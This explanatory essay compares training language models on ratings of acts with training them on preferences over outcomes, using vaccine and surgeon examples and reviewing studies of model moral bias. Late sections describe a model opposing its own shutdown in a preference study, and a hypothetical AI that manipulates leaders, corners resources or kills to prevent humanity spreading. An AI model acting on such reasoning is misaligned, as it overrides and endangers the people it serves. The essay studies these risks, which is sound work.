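Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should try to remove these biases. They argue that many biases are useful shortcuts and that removing one is never neutral, because somebody has to decide what should replace it. Their example is a driverless car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. Both staying on course and turning favour a particular outcome.

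In a paired-frame test of the deer dilemma, a model that says "no" to both versions lets the deer suffer in one and die quickly in the other. A consistent model would choose the same outcome in both versions, and it would get a perfect score in OMIT whichever outcome it chose. If a quick death is better, the biased model reaches the better outcome in one version, while a consistent model reaches it in both or neither. Training for consistency can therefore make the results better or worse, and a developer won't know which without checking the outcome the model settles on.

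Someone who accepts a constraint against killing may also object to using the test as a score. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that acting or not acting is morally better, but anyone who tries to minimize it treats a principled refusal to kill as a fault.

Leaving things alone can also be sensible when the default is evidence about which option is better. Lee and colleagues worry about a model that would let scheduled surgery go ahead but wouldn't arrange the same surgery for a patient without an appointment. The two patients have identical prospects in a test, but hospitals usually schedule surgery because a doctor examined the patient and thought it worthwhile. An assistant that knows less than the doctor might reasonably defer to that judgment. Leaving the default in place does harm when nobody chose it, as with a patient whose referral went missing.

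Dentella and colleagues' argument is much less convincing when they extend it to biases that appear only in models, including the "no" bias. A person can have reasons to care whether they caused a death, but the phrasing of a question about a roommate is no reason to help or not to help. The harm from either bias also depends on whether people follow a model's advice, which Maier told Dolan his team hadn't studied.

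## Training on ratings of acts or on preferences over outcomes

Chat models lean towards inaction and towards the word "no", but nobody has shown that they learned either habit from the people who rated their replies. We can still work out what ratings alone would teach a model. Suppose the assistant that manages a family's medical appointments has to choose between 7 vaccine deaths and 10 disease deaths per 10,000 children. Developers train two copies of it on answers from the same raters, who we assume for now all agree. The raters think 7 deaths are better than 10, but they also think that causing a death is twice as bad as letting one happen.

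### One group of raters, two assistants

The first copy learns from the raters' judgments of what the assistant did. Booking the vaccine causes 7 deaths, which count as 14, while not booking it allows 10. The reward model learns to score booking at −14 and not booking at −10. The formula that turns scores into probabilities converts this four-point difference into a 98% chance that a rater prefers the assistant that didn't book, so training steers this copy away from booking.

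The second copy learns from the raters' ranking of the two death tolls. Booking scores −7 and not booking scores −10, so this copy books. If each copy looked after a million children, 1,000 would die under the act-trained model and 700 under the outcome-trained one. The raters' own ranking favors the second result, which has 300 fewer deaths.

The outcome-trained model looks much worse if it could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. One death is better than five, so it kills him. Doubling the weight of a caused death wouldn't stop the act-trained copy either, because 2 is still less than 5. But people object to this killing not only because the surgeon causes it, but also because the patient was safe and the plan needs his body. If the raters condemn the operation, they must count his death as worse than five deaths, so suppose they count it as 20.

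| Choice | Deaths | Score from ratings of acts | Score from rankings of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the vaccine | 7 per 10,000 | −14 | −7 |
| Don't book it | 10 per 10,000 | −10 | −10 |
| Kill the patient | 1 | −20 | −1 |
| Let the five die | 5 | −5 | −5 |

The raters gave four answers: 7 deaths are better than 10, one death is better than five, don't book, and don't operate. Each copy behaves in line with two of them. Someone inferring the raters' values from the act-trained model's choices would conclude that they wanted more children to die, and from the outcome-trained model's choices, that they approved of killing patients for their organs. Better training wouldn't help, because each copy has already learned the raters' answers to the one kind of question it was trained on.

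Real raters disagree, so the result also depends on how developers combine their answers. Suppose ten raters mark both options on a 100-point scale. Six put booking 20 points above not booking, and four put it 50 points below. On average, booking comes out 8 points behind, so a model trained on average marks refuses. If the raters instead pick the better of two replies, booking wins by six votes to four, and a model trained on the votes books. A minority with strong views may also have moved the average in the vaccine studies, where the average limit that Ritov and Baron's students accepted was about 5.5 deaths, although most of them showed no bias.

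Training can also turn a narrow majority into a fixed policy. If 60% of people favor booking, it leads by only 0.4 points on the reward model's scale, but a model that always picks the higher-scoring reply will book every time. So a minority with a strong omission bias may have no effect on what a model trained on votes does. In the brain-damage story, people preferred the riskier option of doing nothing in only 13% of comparisons, so a model trained on ratings of acts would learn to treat the patient, as would one trained on preferences over outcomes. The two models should differ mostly where a majority condemns the act that has the better result.

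### Harm at a lower price

When a model has to choose between harms, training it on ratings of acts can push it towards the larger one, because raters give more weight to deaths it causes than to deaths it allows. Suppose an AI system has to cut a hospital's budget. It could switch a ward to a cheaper drug whose side effects will kill 6 patients, or let a cancer screening contract lapse, after which 10 people will die of undetected tumours. If caused deaths count double, switching the drug scores −12 and letting the contract lapse scores −10, so training rewards the model for the option that leads to four more deaths.

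The training algorithm makes the model drift towards replies that score higher, so the model can end up using a loophole without looking for one. Training can lead it to indirect harm in the same way. In the story about the liver transplant list, more people objected to lowering the man's score than to raising everybody else's, so a model trained on their ratings would learn to raise everybody else's.

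Raters may also miss an omission. Anyone who reads an assistant's summary of a patient's notes can spot a sentence that looks wrong, but only someone who knows the patient will notice that the summary leaves out his penicillin allergy. Raters who don't notice the omission won't lower their rating for it, whatever they think about doing and allowing harm.

Training a model on outcomes doesn't favor omissions or detours, because the model's score depends only on the result. For the same reason, it penalizes lying, coercion or killing only when these lead to a worse result.

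### Choices about driverless cars, and statements about harm

Some existing data mix judgments of acts with preferences over outcomes. The Moral Machine shows two possible accidents side by side, which looks like a question about outcomes, but the car has to swerve to cause one of them. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) describes how researchers separate the two. The scenarios vary nine features, including age, species, the number of victims and whether the car swerves, and researchers estimate how much each feature shifts people's choices. People choose an option about 60 percentage points more often when it spares more characters than when it spares fewer.

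Staying on course has its own figure, so a developer could train a model on the choices as people made them, or leave that figure out and keep the rest. The first model would inherit any preference people have for letting the car carry on. Leaving the figure out removes only the average effect of that preference, so if people object to swerving mainly when the swerve kills a child, some of that objection will stay in the figure for age.

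bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave such scenarios to 52 language models. Proprietary models and open ones with more than 10 billion parameters came fairly close to human choices, but many exaggerated them. Successive versions of GPT-4 scored above 0.9 for sparing the larger group and for sparing people over pets, where the human figures are about 0.6. This is what we would expect if training turns a majority's preference into a policy, though the study can't show that this is the cause. The models also had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", the format in which Oh and Demberg found that the labels could decide the answer.

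In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 chat models for something closer to act judgments. The models rated statements from a psychological scale, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four of the statements were about *instrumental harm*, which means harming some people for a greater good. An earlier sample of 282 lay people averaged 3.31 on these. Nine models averaged significantly lower, with Gemini 1.5 Pro the lowest at 1.53. One model averaged about the same as people, one was more accepting, and four answered too inconsistently to give a meaningful average.

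These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the lay sample was mostly college-educated, but ordinary chat training seems to have made most of the models stricter than people about causing harm for good ends. Training on ratings of acts could produce this result if the model exaggerated its raters' constraints, but so could training a model to decline dangerous requests.

### Rewarding a rule and rewarding a result

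D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that language models have shown encouraging results at sorting acts into the categories that constraints rely on. But a model that can recognize a broken promise may still break promises, so the effects of rewarding a model's behaviour matter more.

Developers usually train models on people's preferences between replies, which leaves the values implicit. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) wrote the values into the reward instead. They trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. One copy of the model received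 a reward of −3 whenever it defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Another copy's reward was the sum of both players' points.

The first reward depends on an act and the second on a result, but both copies learned to cooperate. The rule-trained copy almost never defected against a cooperator, and during training it came to favour cooperation in general, though its rule didn't require that.

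| Points for both players together | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 6 | 4 |
| Model defects | 4 | 2 |

Cooperating adds 2 points to the total whatever the opponent does. So the result-trained copy could earn the highest possible reward by learning to always cooperate, without learning anything about totals, and that seems to be what happened. When Tennant and colleagues tested it on four other games, it kept cooperating almost regardless of the opponent's last move, even in a game where the highest total required defecting. It also followed the rule the other copy was trained on about as well as that copy did.

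A reward for results can therefore teach a rule about acts, if following the rule gave the best result throughout training. Something similar seems to happen when people keep a rule because it has served them well. A larger model might have detected that the new game was different. But a developer can't assume that a model trained on outcomes chooses by outcomes unless following the obvious rule gives a worse result in some training cases, as "never act" would in a vaccine question with the default reversed.

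*MoralReason* (2025) reports an attempt to train models to reason according to a chosen moral theory, and tests them on dilemmas unlike those in their training. Training a model towards deontology raised its score for agreeing with that theory by 0.45, to 0.657. Its scores for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on total well-being, and for virtue ethics ended at 0.265 and 0.079. The three scores add up to 1, so about a third of the total still went to the other two theories. A model trained towards utilitarianism agreed more exclusively with its theory.

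*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) turns preferences over outcomes into examples of acts. The researchers wrote one formula for a self-interested player and another for a morally motivated one, calculated each player's best choices in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, and trained GPT-4o to copy them. A developer could do the same with people's rankings of outcomes, but the model would then learn from acts calculated from those rankings, including acts that the people who supplied them would condemn.

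In all three experiments, the researchers decided what the rule, theory or formula recommended. The results show that training can push a model towards a particular kind of reasoning, but not what it would learn from ordinary raters, who disagree, misread cases and sometimes condemn an act that leads to the outcome they prefer.

### Changing the preferences a model states

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, comes closest to training a model on outcome preferences. They describe two situations to a model and ask which it prefers, ten times in each order. They then fit a score for each situation to many such comparisons, much as a reward model does for replies. For GPT-4o, the scores correctly predicted 92% of held-out comparisons, while scores fitted to random answers predicted 50%.

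Some of their 500 situations are only outcomes, such as physicists discovering a new particle, but others include acts, such as the model itself stopping an attempt to shut it down. If a model ranks the shutdown situation low, its score can't show whether that reflects a preference against the result or against doing such a thing.

Mazeika and colleagues then simulated a citizens' assembly. They had a language model play a group of Americans with ages, jobs and incomes taken from census data, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the group's preferences. Llama's agreement with the majority of the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on a test. But no citizens took part, so Llama may have learned another language model's predictions of what Americans want.

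A less prominent result, on whether the model's choices match its own scores, matters more here. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and checked how often it chose the option it had scored highest. It did so 36.6% of the time before the fine-tuning and 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues correctly point out that the training mostly preserved the link between scores and choices, but the link was weak to begin with. Teaching a model to state a ranking is different from rewarding it for results, and a developer who does only the first may get a model that ranks 7 deaths as better than 10 but still doesn't book the vaccine.

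A model's stated ranking can also shift when it reasons before answering. For some models, the fitted scores implied a higher value for lives in one country than in another. A forum post, *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, quotes Mazeika as saying that adding reasoning brings these exchange rates much closer to 1, where the lives count equally.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trained one copy of a model on people's judgments of acts and another copy on the same people's rankings of outcomes, and no published study seems to have done so. The vaccine and surgeon examples are therefore untested predictions calculated from assumed weights.

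To compare the two kinds of training fairly, researchers would show raters each choice under both defaults and ask them to judge what the assistant did. The same raters would rank the outcomes, with no assistant mentioned, on a different day, because people who have just condemned an act may play down its benefits. The researchers would train one copy of a model on each set of answers and leave a third copy unchanged. They would then present new choices to all three copies and let them answer in free text, so that a bias towards the word "no" isn't mistaken for a refusal.

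The reversed default would show whether the act-trained copy had learned to avoid acting or to avoid the vaccine. If the two trained copies behaved alike, raters may judge acts mostly by their expected results, or both copies may have learned the same simple habit, as the copies of Gemma did. The researchers could also count the reversals in the same people's answers and check whether the gap between the models was larger or smaller than the gap between the raters' own answers.

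### Why ask people to judge acts?

Some AI safety researchers favour an *approval-directed agent*, which takes whatever act its overseer would rate most highly, over a goal-directed agent, which pursues a result. One of their reasons is that judging an act requires only an opinion about the next step, whereas judging results properly would require evaluating the whole future that the act leads to. They also expect an approval-directed agent to tolerate errors better. A system given a slightly wrong goal may keep pursuing it over people's objections, but an approval-directed agent would do something else once its overseer disapproved.

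Approval is not the same as a constraint, though. An overseer who compares costs and benefits would approve of booking the vaccine, and the assistant would book it. The proposal specifies who judges the act and when, but not what they should consider. Someone who worries about an AI trusting its own clever plans can therefore support act ratings without counting a death caused by an act as two deaths.

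The safety of a model trained on preferences over outcomes also depends on how accurate its forecasts are. If it overestimates how often transplants succeed, it could kill patients for their organs without saving anyone. The raters had no chance to object to this method because the developers asked them only to compare numbers of deaths.

The case of the 300 children is the main argument for outcome training. When a parent refuses the vaccine out of reluctance to cause a death, one family bears the extra risk. An assistant trained on act ratings would apply the same reluctance to every family it served, including those who would have accepted the vaccine. If Baron is right that the reluctance is a mistake, the assistant would repeat it on a large scale. A defender of constraints can answer that outcome training would also repeat a mistake on a large scale, because an AI surgeon trained on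 outcomes would kill whenever doing so saved more lives.

### Could rules against harm make an AI dangerous?

D'Alessandro argues that a model with human constraints, which sometimes allows more deaths, is not necessarily safer. He considers moderate deontology, which weighs harms more heavily than benefits without forbidding harm absolutely. Many deontologists also weigh doing harm more heavily than allowing it. He describes an argument by the philosophers Mogensen and MacAskill that these weights imply paralysis.

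1. Almost any act, such as leaving the house a minute later, slightly changes when other people conceive children, so different people come to exist.
2. Those people and their descendants will suffer many harms and enjoy many benefits, and whoever left the house late helped to cause them all.
3. Harms count for more than benefits, so the act comes out badly unless the benefits are vastly greater.
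4. Someone who does nothing at all merely allows the harms that happen anyway.
5. So it is better to do nothing, and the same reasoning applies to nearly every act.

The arithmetic is the same as in the vaccine example. Suppose leaving late causes 100 deaths that wouldn't otherwise have happened and prevents 100 others. A rater who consistently counts caused deaths double should score leaving late −200 and staying put −100. No real rater would do this, because nobody blames a person for deaths they couldn't foresee.

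D'Alessandro thinks Unruh (2023) found the right reply. According to Unruh, doing harm is worse than allowing it only if the act raises somebody's risk beforehand. Leaving the house late doesn't raise any particular person's risk, so it needs no special justification.

A system without that reply might do something worse than stand still. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that concludes it is wrong to create people, because the benefits of most lives don't greatly exceed the harms. If it suspects that humans will use it to help fill the galaxy with people, it might act to prevent that. A rule such as "ensure that you don't kill innocent people" wouldn't necessarily stop it, because the rule could mean either that the AI must not kill now or that it must minimize its total killings over time. Under the second reading, the AI might kill now to avoid worse violations later.

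An AI that accepts the first reading could still take routes its rules permit. It might persuade a few powerful leaders that people should stop having children, or acquire much of what civilization depends on and refuse to sell it at prices people can afford. These are extreme versions of the lapsed screening contract. Whether a rule against harm covers them depends on how the AI understands harm, coercion and manipulation, and D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can define those concepts precisely.

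D'Alessandro's scenarios involve a system that follows a theory whatever it implies, so they are less worrying for a model trained on ratings. Raters would condemn a campaign to end the human race, whatever theory recommended it. D'Alessandro says that ordinary people tend to abandon a principle when it has terrible implications, but that we can't count on an AI to do the same. A model trained on ratings can learn some of that good sense, but only for the kinds of case that raters have seen. Nobody asks raters about plans to corner the world's food supply, so a reward model has to extrapolate to such cases, possibly from the milder ratings that people give to omissions and indirect harm.

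D'Alessandro doesn't recommend outcome training as the alternative. He says standard consequentialism favours unsafe acts whenever they have the highest expected value, and gives the example of an AI that sacrifices many human test subjects. He argues for putting safety ahead of moral correctness when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, partly because a mistake of that size can't be undone.

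### Rankings of outcomes depend on the question too

Asking about outcomes removes the agent from the question, but it doesn't give developers a neutral measure of what people want. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered a choice like the one in Tanner and Medin's study, between saving 200 of 600 people from a disease for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving them all. In one group, 72% chose the certain option. When they described the same option to another group as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it.

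A reward model trained on the first group's answers would score the certain programme about 0.9 points higher than the other. One trained on the second group's answers would score it about 1.3 points lower. The two models would therefore recommend different programmes for the same epidemic, even though neither group's question included an agent, a killing or a rule.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments of this kind with 49,564 participants. In studies that gave each description to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias. If both groups' ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, a random participant from the higher-rating group would give the higher rating about 64% of the time with the uncorrected effect and 56% with the corrected one,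 where 50% would mean no difference. The corrected effect is about half as large as the average gap between harmful acts and omissions, although the two meta-analyses pooled very different studies.

The meta-analysis excluded studies that asked for preferences instead of moral judgments. Its averages therefore show that moral judgments change with the description, which is a problem for act ratings as well. The disease problem is better evidence about outcome rankings, because people say which programme they favour, but it is an unusually strong case and involves a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. Rankings of two definite results, such as 7 deaths and 10, probably change less with the description.

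Developers can at least find the cases in which wording matters by describing each outcome both ways. Averaged over the two wordings, about 47% of people favour the certain programme, so a reward model trained on both descriptions would treat the two programmes as nearly equal. That seems a fairer summary of these raters than the majority choice under either wording, though it may hide that some of them would settle on one programme after seeing both descriptions.

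### Combining the two kinds of data

The simplest way to use both sets of answers is to take a weighted average of the scores. If the developers give ratings of acts a weight of 30% and rankings of outcomes a weight of 70%, booking the vaccine scores −9.1 and not booking it −10, so the assistant books it. Killing the patient scores −6.7 and letting the five die −5, so it doesn't operate. Many people would accept both answers, and any weight on act ratings between about 21% and 43% produces them.

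But the mixture weakens the constraint. With seven patients to save instead of five, letting them die scores −7, and the model kills. Someone who thinks a surgeon may never do this will object that the training permits it when enough lives are at stake. The experiment by Tennant and colleagues has the same weakness. One copy of Gemma was rewarded with its own points minus a penalty of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and it learned to respect the rule while still playing for points. Defecting gained it only 1 point each time, and if it had gained 5, the same penalty would not have been enough.

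Unruh's condition suggests a better combination, which applies the extra weight only when the act raises somebody's risk. The vaccine lowers every child's risk of death from 10 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000, and nobody can tell beforehand which children it will kill, so a death from the vaccine counts as one death and the assistant books the vaccination. The surgeon raises his victim's risk from almost nothing to certainty, so that death counts as 20 and the assistant refuses, even though the surgery would save seven patients. If a test could identify the children whom the vaccine would kill, vaccinating them would raise their risk, and the extra weight would apply.

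This fits the reasoning of people who accept constraints but support vaccination, though not that of the raters in the worked example, who condemned the booking itself. A developer who applies Unruh's condition overrules those raters on that point and should have an argument for it, such as the interest of a child who would rather have the lower risk.

D'Alessandro discusses another compromise, in which a harm has "twice the weight" of a benefit of the same size. He objects that the closer the two weights get, the more the theory resembles consequentialism. That is a problem for a philosopher defending deontology, but a developer can use a rule that belongs to no pure theory. The more serious problem is that double weight is too strict for the vaccine and too lenient for the surgeon in the worked example.

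Developers could also let the model pursue good outcomes within absolute prohibitions, but then they have to decide how to treat risk. Almost any act has some chance of killing somebody, so a ban on every such act would stop the model from doing almost anything. If the ban applies only above a chance of, say, 1 in 1,000, it gives no guidance when every option exceeds that limit. D'Alessandro's example is a forced choice between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction, where the ability to tell which violation is worse is vital. Outcome rankings could help the model do this. It would follow the prohibition whenever at least one option was permitted, and use the ranking to choose when none was.

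The cases where the two reward models disagree may be the most useful part of the data. When both score the same option higher, the assistant can go ahead. When they disagree and there is time, it can explain the risks and leave the decision to the person responsible, who in the vaccine example is the parent. But the assistant still has to present the figures without slanting them, and a driverless car with half a second to choose can't ask anyone. Asking is also not neutral when silence has consequences, because if the parent never replies, the child goes unvaccinated at one clinic and gets the vaccine at the other.
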